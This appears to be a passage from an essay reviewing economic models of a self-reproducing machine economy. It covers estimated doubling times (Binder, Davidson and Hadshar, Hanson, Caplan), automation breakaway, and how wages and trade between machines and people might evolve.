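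*Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (Pueyo, 2018) builds a scenario on this mechanism. Pueyo, an ecologist, starts from the idea that firms grow mainly by using retained earnings, the income they keep. For all firms together, retained earnings are output minus wages, payments to owners and lenders, wear on equipment, and taxes. Firms that pay people less in any of these forms keep more and grow faster, so competition favours them. Firms with no real owners, or owned only by other firms, would do best. Demand would then be almost entirely firms' own investment. This would happen even though no programmer had chosen growth as a goal, and Pueyo says it would serve no purpose.

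In the steel-and-robot example, a firm that reinvests all its profit is almost three times as large after ten years as one that starts at the same size but pays out a fifth of its profit. But Pueyo deliberately assumes away nearly all political limits on markets and technical limits on machines. In practice, shareholders can replace a board that never pays them, and a new firm needs its first money from someone who will usually want it back. Pueyo also grants that the economy as a whole might not grow as fast as possible if every firm maximised its own growth.

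Firms may also pay out little with their owners' full approval. When profits double each year, a shareholder with enough to live on may well prefer to leave them in the firm. Money then circulates among firms without reaching people, and whether this still serves people depends on whether they can take the money out later.

Selection could also act on the machines themselves. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) model an economy in which each firm runs one machine that lasts for one period. Its software determines how many copies the machine makes of itself before turning the rest of its output into goods for people. An efficient machine makes exactly one copy, to replace itself. People own the firms and a fixed supply of electricity. Firms decide how much power each machine gets but can't edit its software, which the machine passes on to its copies.

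Suppose an error produces a machine that makes 1.01 copies of itself. If buyers can read the software perfectly, they can refuse to pay for such machines, so firms have no reason to give them the power to make extra copies, and the variant doesn't spread. If buyers can't tell machines apart, the variant gets as much power as any other machine and multiplies faster.

Ely and Szentes's main result is that nearly perfect information doesn't solve the problem. In this version, buyers see a slightly noisy measure of how many copies a machine made. Suppose the error is never more than 0.1 in either direction, with larger errors steadily rarer up to that limit. A machine that makes 1.01 copies then produces a reading outside the normal range only 0.5 per cent of the time. Even if buyers scrap all its copies whenever that happens, its descendants increase by about 0.5 per cent each generation. A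 machine that makes 1.03 copies is detected 4.5 per cent of the time, often enough that its line dies out. Small deviations persist because, as a deviation gets smaller, the chance of detection shrinks faster than the reproductive advantage.

In the only stable outcome, machines make only machines and people consume nothing. People still own every firm and all the electricity, but machines and electricity both have a price of zero. This challenges Alexander's argument more seriously than accident or drift does, because people remain the stockholders of last resort but gain nothing from it.

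However, the result depends on special assumptions. If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would detect the machine with 1.01 copies 5 per cent of the time, and strict buyers could eliminate it. More importantly, the variant spreads only because machines pass on their own software, so buyers would stop it immediately if they could install a checked copy of the original in every new machine. The fixed electricity supply also rules out long-run growth, so the model covers what a machine economy would produce but not how fast it could expand.

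### Who would pay for the machines

A loop that can supply itself still needs finance, because somebody has to pay for a new machine before it earns anything. Part of that money now comes from workers' savings, so automation could reduce its own funding if it cuts wages. This is the demand objection with savers in place of buyers, and Edhan and Hellman work out when it no longer holds.

Their model has three sources of income: physical capital, human labour, and artificial labour, meaning AI systems and robots that do work people would otherwise do. Artificial labour produces like a worker, but an owner can buy more of it, as with capital. The breakaway surplus, in simplified notation, is:

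*B = s*₁*K + s*₂*A − T*

*K* is the income that physical capital earns, *A* is the income that artificial labour earns, and *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the shares of *K* and *A* that the owners save. *T* is the smallest investment that will maintain the existing system and automate further tasks at a required pace. Automation breakaway occurs when *B* is zero or more. The formula leaves out workers' savings because the question is whether automation could continue without them.

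In an example economy with an output of 100, capital earns 30, artificial labour 20 and human workers 50. Owners save half of their income of 50, which is 25. If *T* is 28, *B* is −3. If workers save a tenth of their wages, the 5 they save covers the gap, but automation still depends on their savings.

Suppose firms automate more tasks, and the AI is slightly worse at them than the workers were, so output falls to 99. Capital earns 29.7, artificial labour 28, and workers 41.3. Owners now save 28.85. Even if *T* has risen to 28.5 because further tasks cost more to automate, *B* is 0.35, so the economy has reached breakaway although its output has fallen.

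This can happen because automation affects saving both by changing total output and by shifting income from workers to the owners of artificial labour. When output falls, the shift in income must generate enough new saving to cover the extra cost of further automation and replace the saving lost because of lower output. Breakaway is therefore a poor measure of how well an economy works. Edhan and Hellman also take the required pace of automation as given, so their model doesn't explain why firms would automate tasks that machines do worse.

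Breakaway may not last once it is reached. In the basic model, automating the next task gets more expensive as fewer tasks remain, unless the required pace slows. The surplus lasts only if each further step brings in enough saving to cover the added cost.

Breakaway also doesn't require the end of human work. *B* can be positive while people still do essential tasks, and an economy with almost no workers can still depend on what those workers save. Adding artificial labour may even raise total wages, as it does in the basic model when machines are a fairly poor substitute for people. If capital earns 30 per cent of income, total wages rise when the elasticity of substitution is below about 3.3 and fall when it is above that. An elasticity of 3.3 roughly means that if wages rose 1 per cent relative to the cost of machines, firms would use 3.3 per cent more machine work for each unit of human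 work.

Investors who expect wages to shrink might start to phase out workers as a source of finance while workers' savings are still worth having. This can happen if, as Edhan and Hellman assume, raising money from workers costs more than using machine income, and switching between the two quickly is also expensive.

The formula doesn't rely on workers' savings, but it may still rely on other people's. The owners who save half their income in the example could be ordinary shareholders, and if they spent all of their income, *B* would be deeply negative. An economy that needed no human savers would also need firms that kept their profits whatever their shareholders wanted, as in Pueyo's scenario. The machine firms in the two-economy example come close, since they keep 19 of their 20 in profit. If maintaining the machines and continuing to automate took 15, their surplus would be 4.

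Financial self-sufficiency is different from technical self-reproduction, the ability of machines to make every part needed to build more machines. A group of machine firms that cannot make its own chips could still cover its costs if it sold enough to people to buy the chips. Conversely, the machines in the steel-and-robot example can always make more of themselves, but their economy would shrink by a fifth each year if the owners took 60 per cent of annual output.

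## How fast a self-reproducing machine economy could double

The steel-and-robot example used invented machines. To estimate a doubling time for real ones, one can add up the machines, buildings, energy and materials needed to duplicate everything the economy uses, then divide by the rate at which the existing economy produces them.

Suppose a group of mines, factories and power stations is worth 100 units and produces 70 units of new equipment a year, 10 of which replace equipment that wears out. The other 60 add to the stock, so the original plant alone would take 20 months to double it. If the new equipment also starts producing immediately, the stock grows at a continuous rate *r* of 0.6 a year and doubles in ln 2 / *r* years, or about 14 months. Idle machines, slow construction and sales to consumers would all lengthen the doubling time.

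### The input-output estimate

Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the funder Coefficient Giving, applied this method to a whole economy in the series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder used the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other.

For each of 398 industries, Binder worked out the inputs it uses up per dollar of output, the equipment and buildings it needs, and how fast these wear out. Equipment typically loses 10 to 20 per cent of its value a year, and structures 2 to 4 per cent. Adding the roads, water systems and public power plants that firms also rely on raised the total capital stock from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion. Binder then calculated how fast all the industries could grow at the same rate if they reinvested everything, which is the growth rate in von Neumann's model. If labour were free and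 firms ran their plants as they do today, physical output would double in 1.1 years. Less detailed tables for 18 OECD countries gave similar results.

In an economy growing at this rate, construction and machinery would make up about 37 per cent of output, compared with 6 per cent now. Prices would change so much that Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, does not try to convert the result into GDP.

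The next step was to drop the assumption of free labour and add other obstacles one at a time. Each row of this table includes the obstacles in the rows above it.

| Obstacle added | Doubling time, plants used as today | Doubling time, plants staffed day and night |
|---|---|---|
| None (free labour) | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Cost of robots and computing | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Costlier mining and energy | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
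| Construction and delivery time | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| Consumption by people | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

The cost of robots has little effect on the doubling time because robots are cheap compared with the work they replace. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock at a job worth $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks. The cost of computing is much less certain because Binder relies on an estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain, and plausible estimates span a factor of 10,000. With plants used as they are today, the doubling time rises from 1.2 to 2.1 years if robots and computing both cost ten times as much, but a factor of ten covers only part of the range for computing.

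Construction time matters because materials in a half-built factory produce nothing. Binder illustrates this with a one-industry economy. Suppose its capital could grow at 0.8 a year if it worked from the moment someone paid for it. With a delay of *d* years, the capital that starts work today comes from the output of a smaller, earlier economy, so the growth rate must satisfy:

*r* = 0.8 × e^(−*rd*)

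A delay of six months lowers *r* to 0.59 and lengthens the doubling time from 10 months to 14, and a delay of two years lengthens it to 22 months. The full calculation assumes an average delay of six months for structures and one month for equipment. Since builders add materials gradually, an average of six months corresponds to about a year of construction. Most factories today take one to two years to build, although Tesla built one in Shanghai in 168 days.

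Energy is the tightest physical limit. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates how long each industry takes to produce as much of its own product as went into building its capital, directly or indirectly. Steel mills and machine shops take less than three weeks. Electricity generation from today's solar panels takes 1.6 years, so an economy that ran on them would take at least about 13 months to double. Fossil fuels would allow faster growth, but growing fourfold would use up most of the world's oil, and burning enough coal instead would be catastrophic for the climate.

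Binder calls the estimate of a yearly doubling conservative, mainly because it assumes the production methods of 2017, which firms chose when workers were expensive. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* considers what happens if firms choose again. They could do without offices and build cheaper machines that wear out sooner, since a machine that lasts 30 years has little advantage in an economy that doubles every year. They could also return to older methods that use more labour and less equipment, like those of a 1947 steel mill. Together these changes reduce the doubling time to between four and eight months, before accounting for any consumption. The size of each gain is uncertain, partly because few products from 1947 are similar enough to today's to compare.

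Other assumptions are not conservative. Binder assumes that machines can do every job in these industries, so the result can't show whether or when they will. A comment accompanying a repost of Moorhouse's podcast episode *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) makes this criticism, that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but reveals very little about how likely it is.

Totals in dollars can also hide a shortage of a particular product. A reader of the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that production of advanced chips might limit overall growth. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital needed, but accepted that a bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger industry. The reader's point seems partly right, because if nobody can quickly expand the supply of an essential machine, the shortage can stop growth even if the machine accounts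 for a thousandth of spending.

A machine economy would also have to start from today's factories, which mostly don't make what rapid growth requires. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the shift to making those things while keeping people's consumption at or above its present level. With half of output going into investment, plants running day and night, and a construction delay of six months, energy output in the model doubles in 4.3 years and doubles again in another 2.3 years.

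A simpler calculation in the same part treats the machine economy as a separate sector that reinvests all its output and also receives outside investment. If investors put in 13 per cent of GDP each year, the economy's total output doubles in about five years. If they put in only 0.1 per cent, it doubles in about twelve. The smaller investment delays the doubling by only seven years because the sector itself doubles about seven times in that period, which multiplies its size by 128. A machine economy could therefore start very small, but it would still need to buy its first equipment from the human economy.

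### From directed workers to robot factories

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar reached a similar initial speed with much simpler arithmetic in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they describe as a rough research note. They credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting one of their two methods, so the agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

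Davidson and Hadshar divide the process into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, for example by watching through a phone camera and giving advice as they work. They estimate that this could double output per worker, that better-run organisations could triple output, and that former office workers could double the number of people doing manual jobs. Multiplying these gives a factor of 12, which they round to about ten. This gain happens only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

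The tripling looks too high because it rests on top firms being about three times as productive as the average, and some of that gap has causes other than management. When Binder estimated how far AI could close the productivity gap between manufacturing plants, he counted only a third of the gap and attributed the rest to factors such as location, pricing and measurement error.

In the second stage, robots replace the workers and build more robots. No single robot needs to copy itself, as long as a network of factories can together make all the parts and machines. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build things on an atomic scale. Smaller machines can generally reproduce faster, just as bacteria reproduce faster than animals.

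The world's stock of robots most recently doubled in six years. Davidson and Hadshar estimate how quickly robots could double once they build each other, first by comparing a year's manufacturing output with the capital that produces it. US manufacturing adds value equal to about half its physical capital each year, which suggests a doubling time of two years. Paying for labour would lengthen this, but running factories at night and managing them better would shorten it, for a net doubling time of a year or less.

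The other method estimates the doubling time from how long a humanoid robot could take to pay for itself. A robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year would take five months. This estimate is too optimistic because a factory makes robots for many years, so today's price for each robot covers only a small part of the factory's cost. Doubling the number of robots within months would require building new factories just as fast. Allowing for this raises the estimate to between one and two years, though cheap AI designers and managers might bring it back to about one. The main text gives a final estimate of roughly a year, but the appendix ends with "a few years".

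Davidson and Hadshar expect the doubling time to shorten because industries learn as they produce. In most of the industries they list, production has to double between one and ten times before costs halve, and for robots they expect one to five. Halving the cost of robots doubles their growth rate. If robots start with a doubling time of one year and halve it after every three doublings, the first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months, and the three after that take nine months, for a total of just over five years instead of nine. But the learning has to extend to everything robots depend on, and Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that one type of equipment whose cost fell more slowly could hold back the rest.

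### Estimates of months or weeks

Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, notes in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)* that extra factories are less useful today without extra workers to run them. Once industry can make its own workers, he argues, everything it needs can multiply together. As evidence that this could happen quickly, he points out that cyanobacteria can double in 12 hours, and that fruit flies, which have bodies and nervous systems, can multiply a hundredfold in weeks. He expects an economy run by AI to double in well under a year.

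The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that complex organisms reproduce more slowly than simple ones. Shulman agreed, but attributed much of the difference to the effort of finding food and the years that humans spend learning. Within six weeks, farm chickens with unlimited food grow far larger than wild adults, and a trained AI system can be copied without training it again. These are good replies to the claim that fast reproduction is physically impossible, but they don't help much in estimating how fast a chip factory could reproduce, because chickens have nothing like a chip factory's supply chain.

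Hanson's estimate of a week to a month rests partly on history. The world economy doubled about every 900 years under farming, some 250 times as fast as under hunting and gathering. Industry cut the doubling time to about 15 years, another 60-fold increase in speed. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson assumed that the next jump would be similar in size. Dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives a range of about three weeks to three months, which is slower than the article's week to a month. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later version of the forecast, "every few months or faster", that fits the arithmetic better. For both versions, two past jumps are very little evidence for the size of a third.

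Hanson also gave a mechanism in the blog post *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*. Factories can double physical capital in a few weeks to a few months, but the number of workers can't double nearly as fast. If machines could replace almost all workers, output would grow in proportion to capital. Economists call this an AK model, after the equation *Y = AK*, where *Y* is output, *K* is capital and *A* is a constant.

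Binder's figures help to explain why his estimated doubling time is so much longer. A machine shop can quickly do as much machine-shop work as went into its own equipment, but it also has to supply power stations, mines and construction firms, and wait for what they supply in return. The whole economy can therefore take a year to double even if many of its factories could produce their own industry's share of their equipment in weeks.

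New technology might close part of the gap. Binder sketches a solar grid with thin panels that last only a year, and calculates that, counting only energy, the grid could double every ten days to a month. Robots and chips need longer supply chains, and Binder leaves open whether their production could double as fast.

### The sceptics

The economist Bryan Caplan rejected even the slower estimates. In June 2016 he wrote on Econlib that "the global economy will never double in size annually, much less monthly". He expected political, economic, technological and social bottlenecks to prevent it, and thought Hanson lacked the extraordinary evidence the claim needed.

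Hanson replied that one could have made the same argument against the jumps to farming and industry, and that a city or nation would have strong reasons to remove the obstacles if doing so might let it dominate the world. In a further response on Econlib, Caplan argued that faster growth meets more obstacles, so an economy would have to overcome them at an accelerating rate, and that something as simple as zoning could slow it. He put the chance of monthly doubling at less than one in a million even if brain emulations existed. He also predicted, without having surveyed them, that at least 95 per cent of empirical growth economists would agree with him.

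Caplan was right that the evidence for monthly doubling was thin, and it still is. The case against yearly doubling is weaker now, because Binder's tables provide some of the physical evidence that was missing in 2016. The political objection is still unanswered, because the tables don't cover whether a planning authority would let anyone build the factories.

Many economists expect slow growth because tasks that still need people would hold back the rest, as in the robot inspection example. Such work also becomes more expensive relative to everything else, an effect known as cost disease. Binder says most economists predict that AI will add at most a few percentage points to growth. He thinks this amounts to predicting that full automation won't happen.

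Binder argues that if a few tasks still needed people, labour would still limit growth, but only later. If people had to do one task in 20, workers released from the other 19 could take it on, and production could grow 20-fold, or a little over four doublings, before running short of labour. This assumes that the workers have the right skills or can learn them in a few years. Once production had grown that much, its growth would slow to the rate at which the human workforce grows, unless machines could do the remaining tasks by then. Binder thinks they probably could, but the input-output tables can't show this.

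### Which limits apply to a separate economy

Some of these objections hardly affect a machine economy that trades little with people. Parents may always want human babysitters, and singing may remain a human job. This would slow the growth of an economy that includes those services, but a robot factory needs neither. Slow adoption of AI by human-run firms also matters less if machine firms can buy from each other. Binder's basic calculation has no exports or consumers, so it describes a separate machine economy better than the world economy.

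Human work limits a separate machine economy only if that economy still needs it. The amount of trade between the two economies is a poor guide to whether it does. In the two-economy example, machine firms buy inputs worth just 1 from people, but if no machine can supply those inputs, they could limit the rest of the machine economy.

Construction delays, energy, ores and chip production would limit both kinds of economy. They might limit a separate economy more, because it couldn't import what it failed to make. On Earth, sunlight and waste heat set a further limit. Shulman puts humanity's energy use at about 10¹³ watts and the sunlight reaching the planet at about 2 × 10¹⁷. Capturing a tenth of that sunlight would provide 2,000 times as much energy as people use now, which is about 11 doublings. An economy that started at today's energy use, doubled every year and used the same energy per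 unit of output would reach that limit in about 11 years, unless it expanded into space.

Regulation falls somewhere in between. A machine economy needs land and legal permission even if it sells nothing to people, so Caplan's point about zoning still applies. Shulman expects some government to allow the building anyway because the profits would be enormous, and cites the United Arab Emirates as a country that has attracted investment this way. But a government would have much less reason to allow it if its country got no share of the profits.

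| Source | Doubling time | Method | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Part 1 | 1.1 years with free labour; 2 to 3 years with all obstacles and consumption | Input-output tables | Full automation; production methods of 2017 |
| *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Part 3 | 4 to 8 months | Same, with methods chosen again for cheap labour | Full automation; no consumption |
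| Davidson and Hadshar | About a year at first; eventually days or weeks | Output compared with capital; time for a robot to repay its cost | Abundant AI labour; costs fall with experience |
| Shulman, in 80,000 Hours | Well under a year | Comparison with living things | Industry can multiply all its inputs, including workers |
| Hanson, in IEEE Spectrum | A week to a month | Size of past jumps in growth | The next jump resembles the last two |
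| Caplan, in Econlib | Never as short as a year | Judgement about bottlenecks | Obstacles multiply as growth speeds up |

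## When machines and humans would trade, and when trade would dry up

A machine economy that doubled every year might still buy from people, even if machines were better at every kind of work. This follows from comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo formalised in 1817. Two parties can both gain from trade if each makes the things for which it gives up less of other goods than the other party would.

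Suppose that in an hour a machine can produce 1,000 designs or do 100 repairs, while a person can produce one design or do one repair. The machine gives up 10 designs for each repair it does, while the person gives up only one. The person and the machine's owner therefore both gain if they trade a repair for more than one design but fewer than 10. If they trade a repair for five designs, the person gets five designs for an hour's work instead of one, and the owner gives up five designs for the repair instead of 10.

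An article on Econlib argues that much of the panic about AI comes from listing tasks that AI does better, which overlooks the gains from trade. But those gains can be very small. A machine can do a repair in 36 seconds that takes a human an hour, so no firm will pay more for the human hour than for 36 seconds of machine time, or a hundredth of a machine-hour. At the bottom of the price range, a human hour is worth only a thousandth of a machine-hour.

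If machines became twice as fast at both tasks, a repair would still trade for between 1 and 10 designs. People would receive as many designs as before, though an hour of their work would buy half as much machine time. If machines instead became ten times faster at repairs alone, machines and people would each give up one design to make a repair, and neither could gain by trading.

Trade also takes time. Together, the two sides can gain at most 9 designs from a repair, and a machine makes that many in about 32 seconds. If explaining the job, waiting for the person and checking the result take more machine time than that, no price suits both sides. If they take longer than the machine needs to make 10 designs, its owner would turn down the repair even if it were free. Waiting could cause the largest loss, because a machine that is stopped for the hour a person needs to fix it makes 1,000 fewer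 designs.

Faster machines make this problem worse. Suppose each deal takes up 20 seconds of machine time, enough to make 5.6 designs. After subtracting those, the two sides have a gain of 3.4 designs to share. If machines double their speed at both tasks but a deal still takes 20 seconds, they give up 11 designs per deal. That is more than the trade gains, so trade stops even though comparative advantage hasn't changed. Machines might speed up their own part of the deal, but they can't make people talk or work much faster.

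Grace (2023) argues in *We don't trade with ants* that humans don't trade with ants because the two can't communicate. Ants could do useful jobs, such as cleaning the inside of pipes, in return for very little, but nobody can explain the job to them. People who doubt that advanced AI would trade with humans often cite the ant comparison, but people and AI systems can talk to each other, so this obstacle wouldn't apply. The repair example shows that talking must also take little time and effort for trade to happen.

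### What people would earn

The price would settle between 1 and 10 designs per repair, depending on how much repair work there is. If there is more than people can do, machines must do some of it, giving up 10 designs for each repair. Firms would then compete for any human repairer who charged less, pushing the price up to nearly 10. It couldn't go any higher, because firms would use machines instead.

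*We Won't be Missed*, by the economist Pascual Restrepo, derives a similar result for a whole economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do any kind of work given enough computing power. As computing power grows, wages converge to the cost of the computing power that could replace the worker.

Suppose it takes 5 units of computing to replace an hour of an accountant's work, and each unit adds $4 to output. No firm will pay the accountant more than $20 an hour, and competition between firms keeps the wage from falling much below that. If 100 accountants work alongside 500 units of computing, labour earns half of all income. After computing has doubled ten times, the accountants still earn $20 an hour, but labour's share of income has fallen to about a thousandth.

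Restrepo argues that machines in a growing economy would end up doing even the kinds of work that people do. This seems to conflict with Ricardo's theory, which might suggest that machines should leave some kinds of work entirely to people. Restrepo's reason is that the supply of human work is roughly fixed. If machines made ever more designs and left every repair to people, for example, the economy would soon have far too few repairs. It needs more of both to keep growing, so machines end up doing both. Even in Ricardo's original example, only one of the two countries has to specialise.

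The argument applies to bottleneck work, which might include producing energy, delivering goods and doing scientific research. Output can't grow without limit unless the quantity or price of this work also grows without limit. Supplementary work, such as arts and crafts, hospitality or customer support, can stay at the same level without holding back growth or becoming extremely expensive, so people may keep some of it for themselves.

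In Restrepo's model, people keep these jobs because so many are available to do them that wages are low. The jobs pay less than it would cost to replace the worker with a machine, and if they paid more, firms would automate them.

Restrepo's argument is weak on work that people want other people to do. Restrepo assumes that enough computing power can make up for any lack of human touch, and asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if they could have a tireless system as skilled as the world's best. Some people probably would, and their demand could raise therapists' wages. But it would create little trade with machines, because robot factories don't need therapy.

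*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) describes a different exception. In its model, even if an AI far exceeds people in every field, they can earn more than it does if they are valuable enough as coordinators. For instance, someone who made a group of 1,000 machines 1 per cent more productive would add as much as ten extra machines. But in one scenario the paper plots, even the coordinators' wages fall as AI improves, and other workers lose their jobs.

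Restrepo's result describes a distant limit, and wages could be much higher before the economy reaches it. People with the last skill that machines lack, like the robot inspectors in the earlier example, could charge a great deal for it. If a new algorithm then let machines automate that skill, their wages would drop suddenly. If scarce computing power limited automation instead, wages would adjust gradually.

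Reaching the limit could also take a while. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second and that all the world's computers perform about 10²¹. By those estimates, the computers have the capacity of at most 100,000 brains, and that capacity would have to double 16 to 23 times to match eight billion.

### Whether people could fall back on trading with each other

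If machines offered people poor terms, people could in principle ignore them and go back to farming, building and teaching for one another. Restrepo uses this idea to prove that total wages can't fall below their level before AGI. Suppose 1 per cent of the workforce moved to a zone without AGI and produced as much there as 1 per cent of workers did before. The rest of the economy would lose only what those workers had been adding, which in a competitive market equals their wages. If they produced more in the zone than they had earned outside it, the move would raise total output. That is impossible because a competitive economy already uses its resources as productively as it can, so wages must be at least as high as before AGI.

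The proof covers total wages, so some workers can still lose. It also assumes that labour and computing power are the only scarce inputs. Restrepo acknowledges that the proof fails if the zone needs other finite resources, because people would have to compete with machines for them.

A farmer who rents an acre might harvest 10 sacks of grain a year and pay 2 of them in rent. If a machine firm offered the landlord the equivalent of 12 sacks a year to cover the acre with solar panels, the farmer couldn't match that even by handing over the whole harvest. A farmer who owned the acre could lease it to the machine firm and be better off than before, provided somebody else still had grain to sell. So the fallback works only for people who keep control of land, energy and materials instead of having to rent or buy them.

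Restrepo replies that people as a group also own the land, so their combined income from wages and land would still rise. That's right for the group, but it doesn't help tenants who own no land. He also expects AGI to increase the supply of limiting resources such as land and energy, which would weaken the competition for them.

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, published by the research group Epoch AI, argues that scarce resources will probably win eventually. The argument uses a standard formula for output:

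*Y* = *A* × *L*ᵃ × *K*ᵇ × *W*ᶜ, with *a* + *b* + *c* = 1

Here *A* is technology, *L* is labour, *K* is capital such as factories and roads, and *W* is land. Machines that can fully replace people count as labour. The wage is what one more worker adds to output.

Suppose the exponents are 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land. If machines make the workforce 1,000 times as large and nothing else changes, wages fall by 94 per cent. If capital also grows 1,000-fold, wages fall only by half, and doubling *A* restores them. The large fall therefore requires machine workers to multiply much faster than factories and roads. Barnett thinks this could happen, because the world's computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the US railway network would be a huge undertaking.

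He also thinks that better technology could keep wages up for many years after AGI arrives, but not forever. Productivity growth of 1 per cent a year would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, which seems physically impossible. Once progress slows, adding machines leaves less land and energy per worker, and wages fall as they did when populations grew before the Industrial Revolution.

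In an economy with only human workers, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, because people die and the shortage of labour pushes wages back up. If machines can do all the work, wages can fall to the cost of running a machine. Comparative advantage doesn't prevent this, since people can gain from trade and still earn too little to buy food. Barnett puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. People could still live on dividends, welfare or charity, so he isn't predicting that they will starve.

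In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* (2025), the Stanford University economist Trammell shows how much the result depends on land. If no resource is fixed and machines are perfect substitutes for people, total output is what machines produce plus what people produce, and adding machines leaves wages unchanged. Trammell argues that a kilowatt-hour of electricity would be expensive if a robot could do a person's job with it. This is a reply to the many people who find the result hard to believe because they expect that nobody would pay a decent wage for work a robot could do with so little electricity.

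If machines are good but imperfect substitutes, wages can even rise. One of Trammell's examples uses this formula, where *K* is capital, including machines, and *L* is labour:

*Y* = (√*K* + √*L*)²

With *L* fixed at 1, increasing *K* from 1 to 100 raises the wage from 2 to 11 but lowers labour's share of output from 50 to 9 per cent.

Trammell thinks the pressure from fixed resources is weak because natural resources now receive only a small share of spending. This is reasonable for the near future, but today's share is weak evidence about an economy that has doubled ten times. Barnett commented that he and Trammell largely agree about the conditions under which wages fall. Trammell replied that he might be more pessimistic, because capital could also shift away from human workers.

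A tailor needs a sewing machine, but investors will buy one only if it earns as much as other investments. If robot factories return 100 per cent a year, few sewing machines will be worth buying. In Trammell's model, if tools and labour contribute equally to the tailor's output, doubling the productivity of fully automated firms halves the tailor's wage. The wage stays the same only if technology that helps human workers also doubles in effectiveness.

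A commenter in the discussion *Automation only decreases wages if the economy becomes “decreasing returns to scale”* noticed that workers in this model would do much better if capital couldn't leave the human economy, because the tailor would keep the sewing machine. But this restriction would also have to stop savers from investing in robot factories, so it would help people who live on wages at the expense of people with savings.

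In their review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek likewise conclude that wages could rise or fall, depending on whether output grows in proportion to inputs, how important natural resources are, and what kind of work new technology makes more productive.

Skills could disappear too. *Burning the Bridge* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models a country whose firms replace local workers with AI agents from foreign suppliers. As local skills decline, going back to human workers becomes more expensive, so the suppliers can charge more when contracts come up for renewal. A human economy that stopped doing a kind of work might have the same problem if it needed to start again.

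### How trade could spread machine growth to people

Growth in one economy can benefit another through the terms of trade, the price of what an economy sells relative to the price of what it buys. If the machine economy produced far more designs while people did the same number of repairs, each repair should buy more designs, and people would become richer without working harder or inventing anything.

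*The World Income Distribution* (Acemoglu and Ventura, 2002) builds a theory of growth across countries on this mechanism. Each country in the model makes different products. A country that builds up capital faster than the others has more to export, so the prices of its exports fall. Investing there becomes less profitable, and its growth slows. Other countries get better prices for their exports, so they invest more and grow faster. In the long run, all countries grow at the same rate, even if they trade only a little.

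The evidence for the price effect is indirect. Between 1965 and 1985, the terms of trade of faster-growing countries didn't generally worsen. Acemoglu and Ventura argue that better technology can raise both a country's income and the price of its exports, which would hide the effect. They therefore tried to isolate the growth that came from countries catching up with their expected level of income. Each extra percentage point of this growth was associated with a fall of about 0.6 percentage points in the terms of trade.

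Applied to machines and people, the model suggests that even a little trade would eventually bring their growth rates together, but this could take a very long time. For countries that export 30 per cent of their income, the model implies that half the gap between a country's relative income and its long-run level closes in about 60 years. If exports were only 2 per cent of income, this would take about 900 years by the same formula. Both figures assume ordinary growth rates, so they are only a rough guide to an economy that doubles every year.

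The mechanism also fails if buyers can easily switch between the two sides' products. This problem matters more in the scenario because machines could make most of what people sell. In the repair example, plentiful designs could raise the price of a human repair to 10 designs but no higher, since machines can do repairs themselves at that price.

The two-economy example shows how small the direct benefit might be. People spend about 101 in total, including 2 on machine goods. If those goods halve in price, people can buy the same amount for 1, and their real income rises by about 1 per cent. If people never buy more machine goods than they do now, their real income would rise by only about 2 per cent even if the goods became free.

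The benefit is larger if people buy more as prices fall. If they keep spending 2 per cent of their budget on machine goods, each halving of the price raises their real income by about 1.4 per cent. A price that halved every year would then add 1.4 percentage points to annual human growth, which is a lot by ordinary standards but tiny compared with the growth of an economy that doubles. If people spent 20 per cent of their budget on machine goods, each halving would raise their real income by about 15 per cent. The growth humans gain from trade therefore depends heavily on what they want to buy and whether machine firms make it.

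However, prices might not fall as fast as costs. In Levy Yeyati's model, foreign suppliers of agents bargain with local firms over the saving from replacing workers. If a worker costs $10 for a task and an agent costs the supplier $1, a supplier with 15 per cent of the bargaining power gets 15 per cent of the $9 saving and charges $2.35. The buyer keeps the rest, but the country may still lose if wages have already fallen to the lowest level that people will accept, because displaced workers are then left without paid work. In that case, in calculations based on Brazil's economy, a supplier share of about 15 per cent is enough for further use of agents in local services to reduce the country's value added, however cheap the agents are to run.

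For industries that export, the figure is about 66 per cent, because cheap agents help them sell more abroad, and those sales pay for the agents. The human economy might likewise gain more from agents that helped people make something machine firms would buy than from agents that replaced people in serving one another.

### Models in which trade fails

*Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless*, by Huan Cai and colleagues, models machines and people who don't trade even when they have good products to offer each other. A fixed amount of money circulates among agents, which can be people, AI systems or whole countries. Each agent spends a fixed fraction of its money on other agents' products and the rest on its own. An agent keeps the money it spends on its own products, but money it spends elsewhere returns only when another agent buys from it.

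Not trading is always an equilibrium in this model, meaning that no agent can do better by changing only its own behaviour. If machine firms buy nothing from people, any dollar that people spend on machine goods never returns to the human economy, so people are better off buying from each other. The same reasoning applies to machine firms if people buy nothing from them.

Two agents will trade only if each gets at least twice as much benefit per dollar from the other's products as from its own. If both spend all their money on each other's products, each holds half the money in the long run. An agent that stopped buying from the other would gradually collect all the money. So an agent keeps trading only if spending half the money on the other's products benefits it at least as much as spending all of it on its own.

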